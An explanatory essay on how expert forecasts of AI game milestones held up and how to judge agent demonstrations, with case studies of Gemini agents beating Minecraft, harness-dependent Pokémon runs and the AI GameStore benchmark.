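Pluribus, the poker program from Facebook and Carnegie Mellon University, arrived about six months before the forecast date. Agent57 beat the Atari baseline five years early. The forecast dates for Angry Birds, StarCraft and 20-minute Atari all passed without a success. DeepMind's AlphaStar came close at StarCraft in 2019, ranking in the top 0.15% of players on the European server, but it did not beat the best players.

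Three of the five unmet milestones in the table limit how much practice the system gets. According to the survey, AlphaGo had probably played a hundred million games of Go against itself, while Lee Sedol had played perhaps 50,000 in his life. Agent57 met the Atari milestone by playing each game for years. The respondents seem to have underestimated what almost unlimited practice could achieve and overestimated how soon systems would learn quickly.

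The milestone closest to general game playing involves a randomly chosen game. The system may train on other games first, but then gets only ten minutes with the chosen one. Agents have come much nearer to this since 2023. GPT-6 Astra learned most of the ARC-AGI-3 levels in fewer actions than the median person, and Lumine 2 made hours of progress in commercial games that weren't in its training data. But the ARC-AGI-3 games are small and don't advance until the player acts, and Lumine 2's developers didn't compare it with novices after ten minutes. The survey's random choice of games, "including difficult ones", is a harder test than either, so the 2028 forecast could still turn out about right.

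### Why the errors are hard to measure

Because the forecasts are about what is "feasible", a success before the forecast date shows that a forecast was too late, but the lack of one doesn't show that it was too early, since a large laboratory may have been able to do the task but had other priorities. Angry Birds is the clearest example. Zhang and colleagues point out that university teams with modest computing power won its AI competition in most years, and that perhaps no large organisation had tried. The competition's organisers, however, thought the task was out of reach because deep learning didn't suit it well. According to *Atari early*, a commentary on the Agent57 result, the contest's website cited the survey as pressure to do better, so the forecast may have influenced the outcome a little.

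Small changes in wording can also affect whether a milestone counts as met. Zhang and colleagues count the Atari milestone as met, but Asterisk marks it unmet. The survey question referred to "professional game testers", while Asterisk's version refers to the best human players. Agent57 beat the testers, whose scores on some games are far below the human record. Poker has a similar problem, since beating professionals in an experiment isn't the same as winning the World Series of Poker.

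The method used to combine survey answers can change a forecast by more than the forecast's error. Zhang and colleagues reanalysed the 2016 answers using the median of the numbers that define each person's curve instead of the average of the curves. This moved the Atari forecast from 2025 to late 2033, so the same answers were either five or more than thirteen years too late. It also moved the poker forecast from early 2020 to mid-2021. For the Go milestone, Asterisk gives 2024.5 where the survey's table implies 2034, probably because Asterisk used the typical respondent's answer instead of the averaged curve.

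The form of the question also affects the forecasts. Half the respondents gave a probability for fixed dates and half gave a date for fixed probabilities, and the first group's forecasts are consistently later. In the 2023 round, the first group expected "high-level machine intelligence" (machines that do every task better and more cheaply than people) in 34 years and the second group in 17.

The direction of an error in this survey is more reliable than its size. The Atari forecast was too late under every method, but the poker forecast was too late by an amount that could be noise.

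### Later rounds of the survey

Zhang and colleagues ran another round in autumn 2019. They asked when each milestone would be "achieved and made public", which is much easier to check. The machine learning researchers they surveyed gave the Atari milestone a 50% chance by 2024. DeepMind announced Agent57 about six months after the survey, so the forecast was about four years too late. The researchers' caution was understandable, because the best agents of 2019 had very high average scores but still failed completely on a few games.

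The respondents were roughly right about how many milestones would be met, but much less accurate about which ones. By Zhang and colleagues' analysis, the 2016 forecasts implied that about four of the tracked milestones would be met by January 2022, with a plausible range of one to seven. Two were met. The 2019 forecasts implied 1.65, and one was met. Neither difference is statistically significant.

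Two larger rounds followed, with 738 respondents in 2022 and 2,778 in 2023. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, journal version October 2025) explains that the surveys kept every task from 2016, whether or not the researchers thought AI had already achieved it. As a result, in October 2023 the respondents' 50% date for beating testers at all Atari games was still in the future, three and a half years after Agent57. Respondents also still expected beating novices at half the games after 20 minutes of play to come before beating professionals at all of them, which is the reverse of what had happened.

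Some respondents may not have known about Agent57, and others may have rejected it for the reasons Asterisk did. A typical author at a machine learning conference isn't a specialist in games, so the later rounds measure general opinion in the field more than knowledge of the task. Forecasts for 15 of 18 tasks had moved later since 2016.

### Montezuma's Revenge and "weakly general AI"

Metaculus is a website where people submit forecasts and the site combines them. One of its most popular questions asks when someone will announce the first "weakly general" AI system. To count, a single system has to pass a set of tests, which include:

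- a Turing test of the kind used for the Loebner Silver Prize, a contest in which judges try to tell programs from people;
- the mathematics part of the SAT, the American university entrance exam, at the level of the 75th percentile of students, working from images of the pages;
- Montezuma's Revenge, learned from the screen with the standard controls, exploring all 24 rooms after less than 100 hours of play.

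The mixture of tests makes sense for a question from around 2020, when one group of researchers was improving language models, another was training game agents, and no system did both well. The language tests covered knowledge and reasoning, and Montezuma's Revenge tested whether a system could explore an unfamiliar place with few rewards. One system had to pass every test, so a collection of specialized systems would not count.

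The 100-hour limit was the hard part. At 60 frames a second, it allows 21.6 million frames, and Agent57 needed billions. Go-Explore's famous scores relied on restoring saved emulator states, which a player with standard controls can't do.

Language models then passed the other tests but not the Atari game. In February 2026 Ethan Mollick, a professor at the Wharton School, wrote that leading models had already met several of the criteria, according to Blockchain News. A trader in the prediction market *Will we reach "weak AGI" by the end of 2025?* had bet on no "because of 'Montezuma's revenge' and 'unified system' requirements". When that market opened, the median forecast on Metaculus was 18 October 2025. A Metaculus listing from 2026, with about 1,800 contributors, shows the question still open. Its median is 3 September 2027, and the middle half of the distribution runs from September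 2026 to November 2029.

The date therefore slipped by almost two years while AI systems became far more capable. The most likely explanation is that the outcome now depends on whether anyone will bother to run an old game test under its exact conditions, and a laboratory gains little from teaching its best model one Atari game. The test is also less meaningful now, because a language model has probably been trained on walkthroughs of Montezuma's Revenge, and the limit on playing time doesn't count that training.

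Metaculus has a stricter companion question about when AI will learn the game in under 30 minutes. Over successive snapshots, its median forecast moved from July 2025 to late January 2026 and then to the end of February 2026. Only about 60 people had answered it. In the spring 2025 snapshot, a quarter of the probability was on dates that had already passed, so some forecasters had evidently stopped updating.

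### Did the milestones fall in the expected order?

Only two of the survey's seven game milestones have a date, so the sample is tiny. It still gives some information about order, because any milestone already met comes before all those still unmet.

This gives eleven pairs to compare. The respondents correctly expected poker to come before Atari, StarCraft, 20-minute Atari, the random game and Go, but wrongly expected Angry Birds to come before poker. They also correctly expected Atari to come before the random game and Go, but wrongly expected Angry Birds, StarCraft and 20-minute Atari to come before Atari. They got seven pairs right and four wrong. Guessing would get five or six right on average, and the pairs aren't independent, so this is no evidence of skill.

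Forecasts across the whole survey look slightly better. The forum post *Scoring forecasts from the 2016 "Expert Survey on Progress in AI"* scored the survey's answers about six and a half years later, using the Brier score, the average squared gap between the probability given and what happened (lower is better). Randomly shuffling the forecasts among the milestones gave a score of 0.31. The experts' actual forecasts scored better, which is slight evidence, according to the post, that they knew which areas would move fastest. Text generation and coding progressed faster than the experts forecast, and games and robotics more slowly.

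That verdict on games holds even though the Atari milestone came five years early, because most of the game milestones with forecast dates in that period didn't arrive at all.

### Games and progress elsewhere

Games came first in the sense that poker and Atari were the only two of the 2016 milestones that Zhang and colleagues counted as achieved by January 2022. Language milestones followed within a couple of years. According to *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), experts in mid-2022 thought that writing a good high school history essay, or answering easily searchable questions better than an expert, was still years away. ChatGPT and GPT-4 did both within months.

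But nobody seems to have gotten useful warning from the success in games. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024), the preprint of the later survey, reports that respondents as a group gave high-level machine intelligence a 50% chance of arriving by 2061 in the 2016 survey and by 2060 in the 2022 survey. Between those surveys, programs had mastered poker, the Atari suite and three board games with one training method, yet the forecast moved by only a year. Then ChatGPT and GPT-4 came out, and by October 2023 the date was 2047. Researchers evidently treated language as evidence about general ability and games as something separate. Zhang and colleagues also found no significant correlation between a person's forecasts for the milestones and for human-level AI.

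Some forecasts outside games also moved much further than the Atari one, which moved by nine or ten years even though the milestone was only months away. In Zhang and colleagues' analysis, the 2019 respondents expected AI to match the best entrants in the Putnam competition, a mathematics contest for undergraduates, 29 years earlier than the 2016 respondents had. They expected an AI-written New York Times bestseller about 25 years earlier, a change that Zhang and colleagues think may reflect progress in language models.

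Game milestones came steadily until 2020, but there were few in the next several years, when language models were improving fastest. The timing of progress in the two fields was largely independent, but their methods were connected. AlphaProof applied AlphaZero's training loop to mathematics years after the board games were finished. The surveys couldn't have caught this connection because they asked when a result would arrive, not which technique would produce it.

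## How to read a current agent demonstration

When an agent finishes a famous game, readers have to judge how far the result extends to other games or to work that isn't a game. The earlier cases suggest seven questions to ask.

1. *Which of the four levels of help did the agent get?* Go-Explore beat Montezuma's Revenge by restoring saved positions. The less help an agent had, the more its success should count.
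2. *Who chose the game?* The Stanford organisers chose the games for their competition and kept them secret. A company that picks its own game can quietly drop the ones that go badly, so a target that outsiders named in advance is better evidence.
3. *Do the same weights play other games?* DQN needed a new network for each Atari game. If one set of weights handles many games, confidence should rise.
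4. *Did the training data include the game, or guides to it?* For this reason, SIMA 2's results on ASKA were better evidence than its results on Minecraft. A game that came out after training ended is worth more than a classic.
5. *What did the harness supply?* GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public ARC-AGI-3 games nearly tripled when OpenAI changed two harness settings. Memory and a place to run code help with almost any job, so they take little away from a result. A map or route-finder made for the game takes away more.
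6. *How much practice and money did it take, compared with a person?* Agent57 needed decades of play to pass the human baseline on Skiing. Long practice lowers confidence that the agent could pick up something new.
7. *How many attempts failed?* Lumine 2 finished several big-budget games, but its developers gave no success rates. A published failure rate, even a high one, is more useful than a single video of a win.

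A demonstration with a bad answer can still be impressive, but it predicts performance in a narrower range of situations. For example, it hardly matters that the model was trained on the manual if the agent is meant to work in well-known software, but it matters a lot if the agent is meant to cope with something nobody has written about.

### Four agents in Minecraft

Google DeepMind's Minecraft run of October 2026 is a good example to practise on because Faldor and colleagues published a detailed account that includes its weak points. To win, players have to make tools, build a portal to a dangerous region called the Nether, and collect two ingredients there. They use these to make Eyes of Ender, which help them find and open a second portal, deep underground, that leads to the Ender Dragon.

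The agents received no images of the game. Each one wrote short JavaScript programs for Mineflayer, an open-source library that controls Minecraft characters, and read the text that came back. One program might walk a character to a set of coordinates and mine every piece of iron ore within 16 blocks. The median program ran for 33.5 seconds. Each character had a program running only about 40% of the time, and otherwise waited while its agent read results and wrote the next program. Some press coverage wrongly implied that the agents used images. For example, Leong (2026), in *Google's Gemini AI Agents Beat Minecraft After 27 Hours*, credits them with "multimodal reasoning", which normally means handling images as well as text.

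The game instructions were one paragraph, which stated the goal and left the players to divide the work. Within two hours the team had iron tools, diamonds and a lit portal. DreamerV3, which learned Minecraft from scratch, needed around nine days of continuous play to find one diamond, according to Scientific American. Most of that difference comes from the text Gemini was trained on.

Progress then slowed, and bringing one ingredient back from the Nether took more than six hours, partly because a player burned to death while carrying it. Finding the underground portal went better. An Eye of Ender flies towards the portal when a player throws it, so one agent threw two from different places, recorded each flight every 50 milliseconds and calculated where the lines crossed. The crossing point was 1.3 km from the team's village and 43 metres from the real portal room.

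The team opened the portal after 13 hours and spent the next 14 on the dragon, which killed them 69 times. Beginner's guides explain that ten crystals on top of tall pillars keep restoring the dragon's health. An agent pointed this out only about 21 hours into the run. It then worked out that players could reach the crystals by stacking dirt beside the pillars, and the team destroyed all ten in under five hours. The team killed the dragon 39 minutes later, and the player who struck the last blow had 2.5 of its 20 health points left.

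### The seven answers for Minecraft

*Help.* The agents had a stated goal but no simulator and no way to undo a move, which puts them at the third level, beside DQN. But Mineflayer handled most of the perception for them. It reports exactly which blocks and creatures are nearby, including blocks behind solid rock, and even exposes the dragon's internal state. A plugin plans walking routes. The agents also played on Easy difficulty, where monsters do less damage and hunger can't kill a player. Faldor and colleagues say that playing from pixels with a keyboard and mouse remains much harder.

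*Choice of game.* DeepMind chose Minecraft, but outsiders had set the target. MineDojo, a 2022 research project, listed killing the dragon from a fresh start as one of its moonshot goals, and Scientific American's article on DreamerV3 described it as an even bigger target than the diamond. The company is therefore less likely to have searched for a game its model happened to be good at. DeepMind did choose the interface and the difficulty setting.

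The run's evidence of generality is strongest for the weights. The players were copies of a general-purpose coding agent, and the model behind them, Gemini 4 Argon, also did well on ARC-AGI-3's unfamiliar games.

Faldor and colleagues acknowledge that the model knows a great deal about Minecraft and Mineflayer from its training data, and that the run can't show whether it could play a game it had never seen. The agents could also search the web. None of their programs made a network request and their chat doesn't mention a web source, but they might still have searched outside the game. They spent eight hours in the dragon's region before anyone mentioned the crystals, which suggests that they weren't following a guide.

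*Harness.* The agents had Mineflayer and the tools they use for ordinary software work, including a code workspace, a shell, and private and shared memory. Researchers wrote no helper functions for the game, so the agents wrote their own. Nineteen minutes in, one agent warned the others about a quirk in Mineflayer's crafting command, and a function with the fix appears in 655 of the team's 2,783 programs. This is good evidence of the skills that software teams need.

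The four players used about $520 of tokens before winning at Gemini's introductory price, or $1,040 at the standard price. The whole session, which included a fifth agent that monitored the others and another day of play, cost about $810 or $1,620. The four agents each played for about 27 hours before winning, a total of 109 player-hours, while the median person finishes the main story in 45 hours. They also died 605 times, or about once every 11 minutes for each player. These figures are worse than a person's, but the playing time is far shorter than the years of practice that Atari agents needed.

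*Failed attempts.* The team reports a single run and states that it was the first launch they tried, so there were no failed launches to leave out. That is more than most demonstrations offer, but one success is weak evidence of reliability. If each run succeeds with probability $p$, then $n$ runs all succeed with probability $p^n$. At the usual 95% level, $n$ successes out of $n$ therefore rule out only values of $p$ below

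$$0.05^{1/n}.$$

For one success that limit is 5%, and for ten out of ten it is 74%.

Two hobbyist projects had killed the dragon with other systems shortly before, which suggests that the result wasn't a fluke. One used a single Claude Opus 5 agent on Normal difficulty, with 37 ready-made Minecraft tools. The other played in a known world on the game's easiest setting. DeepMind claims to be first because it used neither kind of help. Hobbyists whose agents failed probably didn't write about it, so the overall success rate is unknown.

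The general-purpose model, the mostly general tools and the honest account of attempts all raise confidence that such agents can manage long programming projects. The familiar game and the exact text descriptions lower confidence that they could cope with an unfamiliar world that they have to see rather than read about. Players who die in Minecraft also come back, so the team could learn about the dragon by losing to it 69 times, while an agent that runs a payroll or a power station can't learn that way. A more informative experiment would run the same agents ten times in a version of Minecraft with altered recipes and monsters.

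### Pokémon with less and less help

Pokémon shows how much a harness can complicate a comparison. In Pokémon Red and the nearly identical Blue, a player explores a region, trains creatures, wins eight gym badges and then beats a set of champions. The games don't require fast reactions, so slow language models can play them. In February 2025 Anthropic began streaming Claude's attempts at Red. Futurism reported that Claude 3.7 Sonnet had won three badges, while Claude 3.5 had stalled in the first town.

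The table shows the main runs. Fable 5 played FireRed, a later remake of Red.

| Date | Player | Game | What the harness supplied | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| February 2025 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Red | Screenshots, facts from the game's memory, a navigation tool, notes, a second Claude as critic | Three badges |
| 2025 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Blue | More help than Claude's | Finished |
| 2026 | Claude Opus 4.7 | Red | New tools for zooming and saving screenshots, but no critic and fewer hints | Finished |
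| June 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | FireRed | Screenshots, with no maps or navigation tool | Finished |
| September 2026 | Jev | Red | A list of choices, plus coaching from Claude Opus 5 | Finished |

GPT models have finished Pokémon Red too. *Claude Plays Pokemon Opus 4.5 follow-up*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that Claude's stream was the best test of progress because other models received significantly more help. So Gemini finishing first doesn't show that it was the better player. *On getting unstuck* attributes Gemini's win to good scaffolding, but much of Claude's later progress to better models.

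Claude's harness also changed. In the discussion under *A year late, Claude finally beats Pokémon*, a reader objected that a new harness for Opus 4.7 seemed to defeat the point. The post's writers replied that the harness had changed fairly often and that Pokémon "is not a rigorous benchmark" because a run takes too long and costs too much. David Hershey, who created the stream, told Engadget that a small set of extra skills might be enough for Claude to finish the game, and that the benchmark would then no longer be interesting.

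Jev chooses from a list of options and is not a language model. *Developer says AI decision model Jev beat Pokémon Red* (Downing, 2026) reports that it finished the game in under a week, but that Claude Opus 5 coached it through its dead ends. The coaching makes it hard to say which model was responsible for the win.

Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* presents the FireRed run as evidence that a stronger model needs less support, since earlier Claude models had struggled even with extra tools. Anthropic didn't publish the harness, the number of steps, the cost or the number of attempts.

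### What Fable 5 already knew

Hu (2026), an outside developer, tried to fill in the gaps in *I replicated the vision-only Pokémon run Anthropic showcased*. Hu examined nine open-source Pokémon harnesses and found that only one showed the model nothing but screenshots. Some that advertised screen-only play also gave the model map coordinates from the emulator's memory. Hu then wrote a harness of about 800 lines that gave Fable 5 the current screenshot, its own notes and a tool for pressing buttons. Every 20 turns, the model replaced its history with a summary.

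Fable 5 won the first of eight badges after 1,785 turns, at a cost of $65.40. Hu stopped the run at 2,000 turns and estimated that the whole game would take tens of thousands of turns and a few thousand dollars. The replication supports Anthropic's claim up to the first badge and makes the rest plausible.

Hu then read the model's reasoning. At turn 78, Fable 5 wrote in its notes that it should go to the next city and collect Oak's Parcel, which it did not receive until turn 219. It also recognised a minor opponent by his opening line and tried to recall which creatures he would use. The model had been instructed, in capital letters, not to rely on its memory of Pokémon games.

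For comparison, Hu ran the same model and harness on Pokémon Crystal. The model never got past the first stretch of road in 763 turns and several restarts, whereas in FireRed it had crossed the equivalent road in both directions and visited two towns by turn 278. Hu concludes that Fable 5 remembers FireRed in much finer detail than Crystal, which probably explains part of the difference. But Crystal was also made for an older console with cruder graphics, and one interrupted session can't separate the two explanations. The notes about Oak's Parcel are stronger evidence of memory, because the name could not have come from the screen.

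Hu proposes testing the model on a version of the game with an altered map, where remembering the original would be a handicap.

### A hundred rebuilt games

All of these runs use games that somebody chose. In *AI GAMESTORE*, Ying, Truong and colleagues (2026) try to sample from the games people actually play. Their ideal is to cover every game people could invent and enjoy, which they regard as a strong form of general game playing.

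The researchers started with about 7,500 titles from the charts of Apple's App Store and the PC store Steam. They kept games with at least 10,000 reviews and an average rating above 4.5 out of 5, and used a language model to judge which of these would suit a short test. Claude Sonnet 4.5 then rebuilt 100 of them as small browser games. Software checked each one for bugs, and a person played it and asked for corrections until it worked. Each game took about half an hour. The researchers published 10 and kept the rest private.

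The 106 human participants each played ten of the games for two minutes. Seven models played every game three times. Because the models are slow, the game paused after every second of play while the model chose its next moves. The prompt included a description of the game, recent screenshots and the model's own notes.

Each score is a percentage of the median human score, with a minimum of 1 and a maximum of 10,000. The researchers combined the 100 scores with a geometric mean, which multiplies them together and takes the hundredth root, so a few huge scores can't hide many failures. The best model scored 8.5, compared with 100 for the median human. The models made almost no progress on 30–40% of the games and usually reached 10–30% of the human level on the others. They also took at least 12 times as long as people. They did worst on games that depend on memory, planning or working out how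 an unfamiliar world behaves. The models did about as badly on puzzles and turn-based games, so slow reactions don't explain the low scores.

The 8.5 depends partly on the arbitrary minimum score. If a model scores 20 on 65 games and fails completely on 35, its geometric mean is $20^{0.65} \approx 7$ with a minimum of 1, but about 3 with a minimum of 0.1. The share of games on which a model fails completely is therefore a more reliable finding than the headline figure.

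Gemini 2.5 Pro, one of the seven models, scored below 10, although in 2025 it had finished Pokémon Blue, a far longer game than any in the sample. The difference shows how misleading a chosen game can be, but the two tests weren't equal. *DeepMind Shows Us the Messy Reality of Agent Building* (2025) reports that nearly the whole appendix of Gemini's technical report was about the Pokémon agent. AI GameStore, by contrast, gave the model a generic harness and two minutes.

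The filters bias the sample towards casual games that players can learn in minutes, and the human players have probably spent years on similar ones. All seven models date from 2025, and ARC-AGI-3 showed how quickly such results go out of date, so a score of 8.5 doesn't predict what GPT-6.2 Astra or Claude Fable 5.2 would get. The design should stay useful for longer than the scores, because the researchers can keep adding games and most of the games stay private.

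Ying and colleagues gave each person one two-minute session per game, so their test can't show whether a player improves over many sessions. Epoch AI's *AI doesn't get better at this board game with practice* (2026) describes a benchmark that measures this. Models repeatedly play Earthborne Rangers, a complex board game, and by July 2026 there was little sign that they learned from earlier games. Faldor and colleagues' agents wrote down lessons as they went, including rules for fighting the dragon. Starting the same agents in a new world with those notes and comparing them with a team that had none would show how much the lessons helped.
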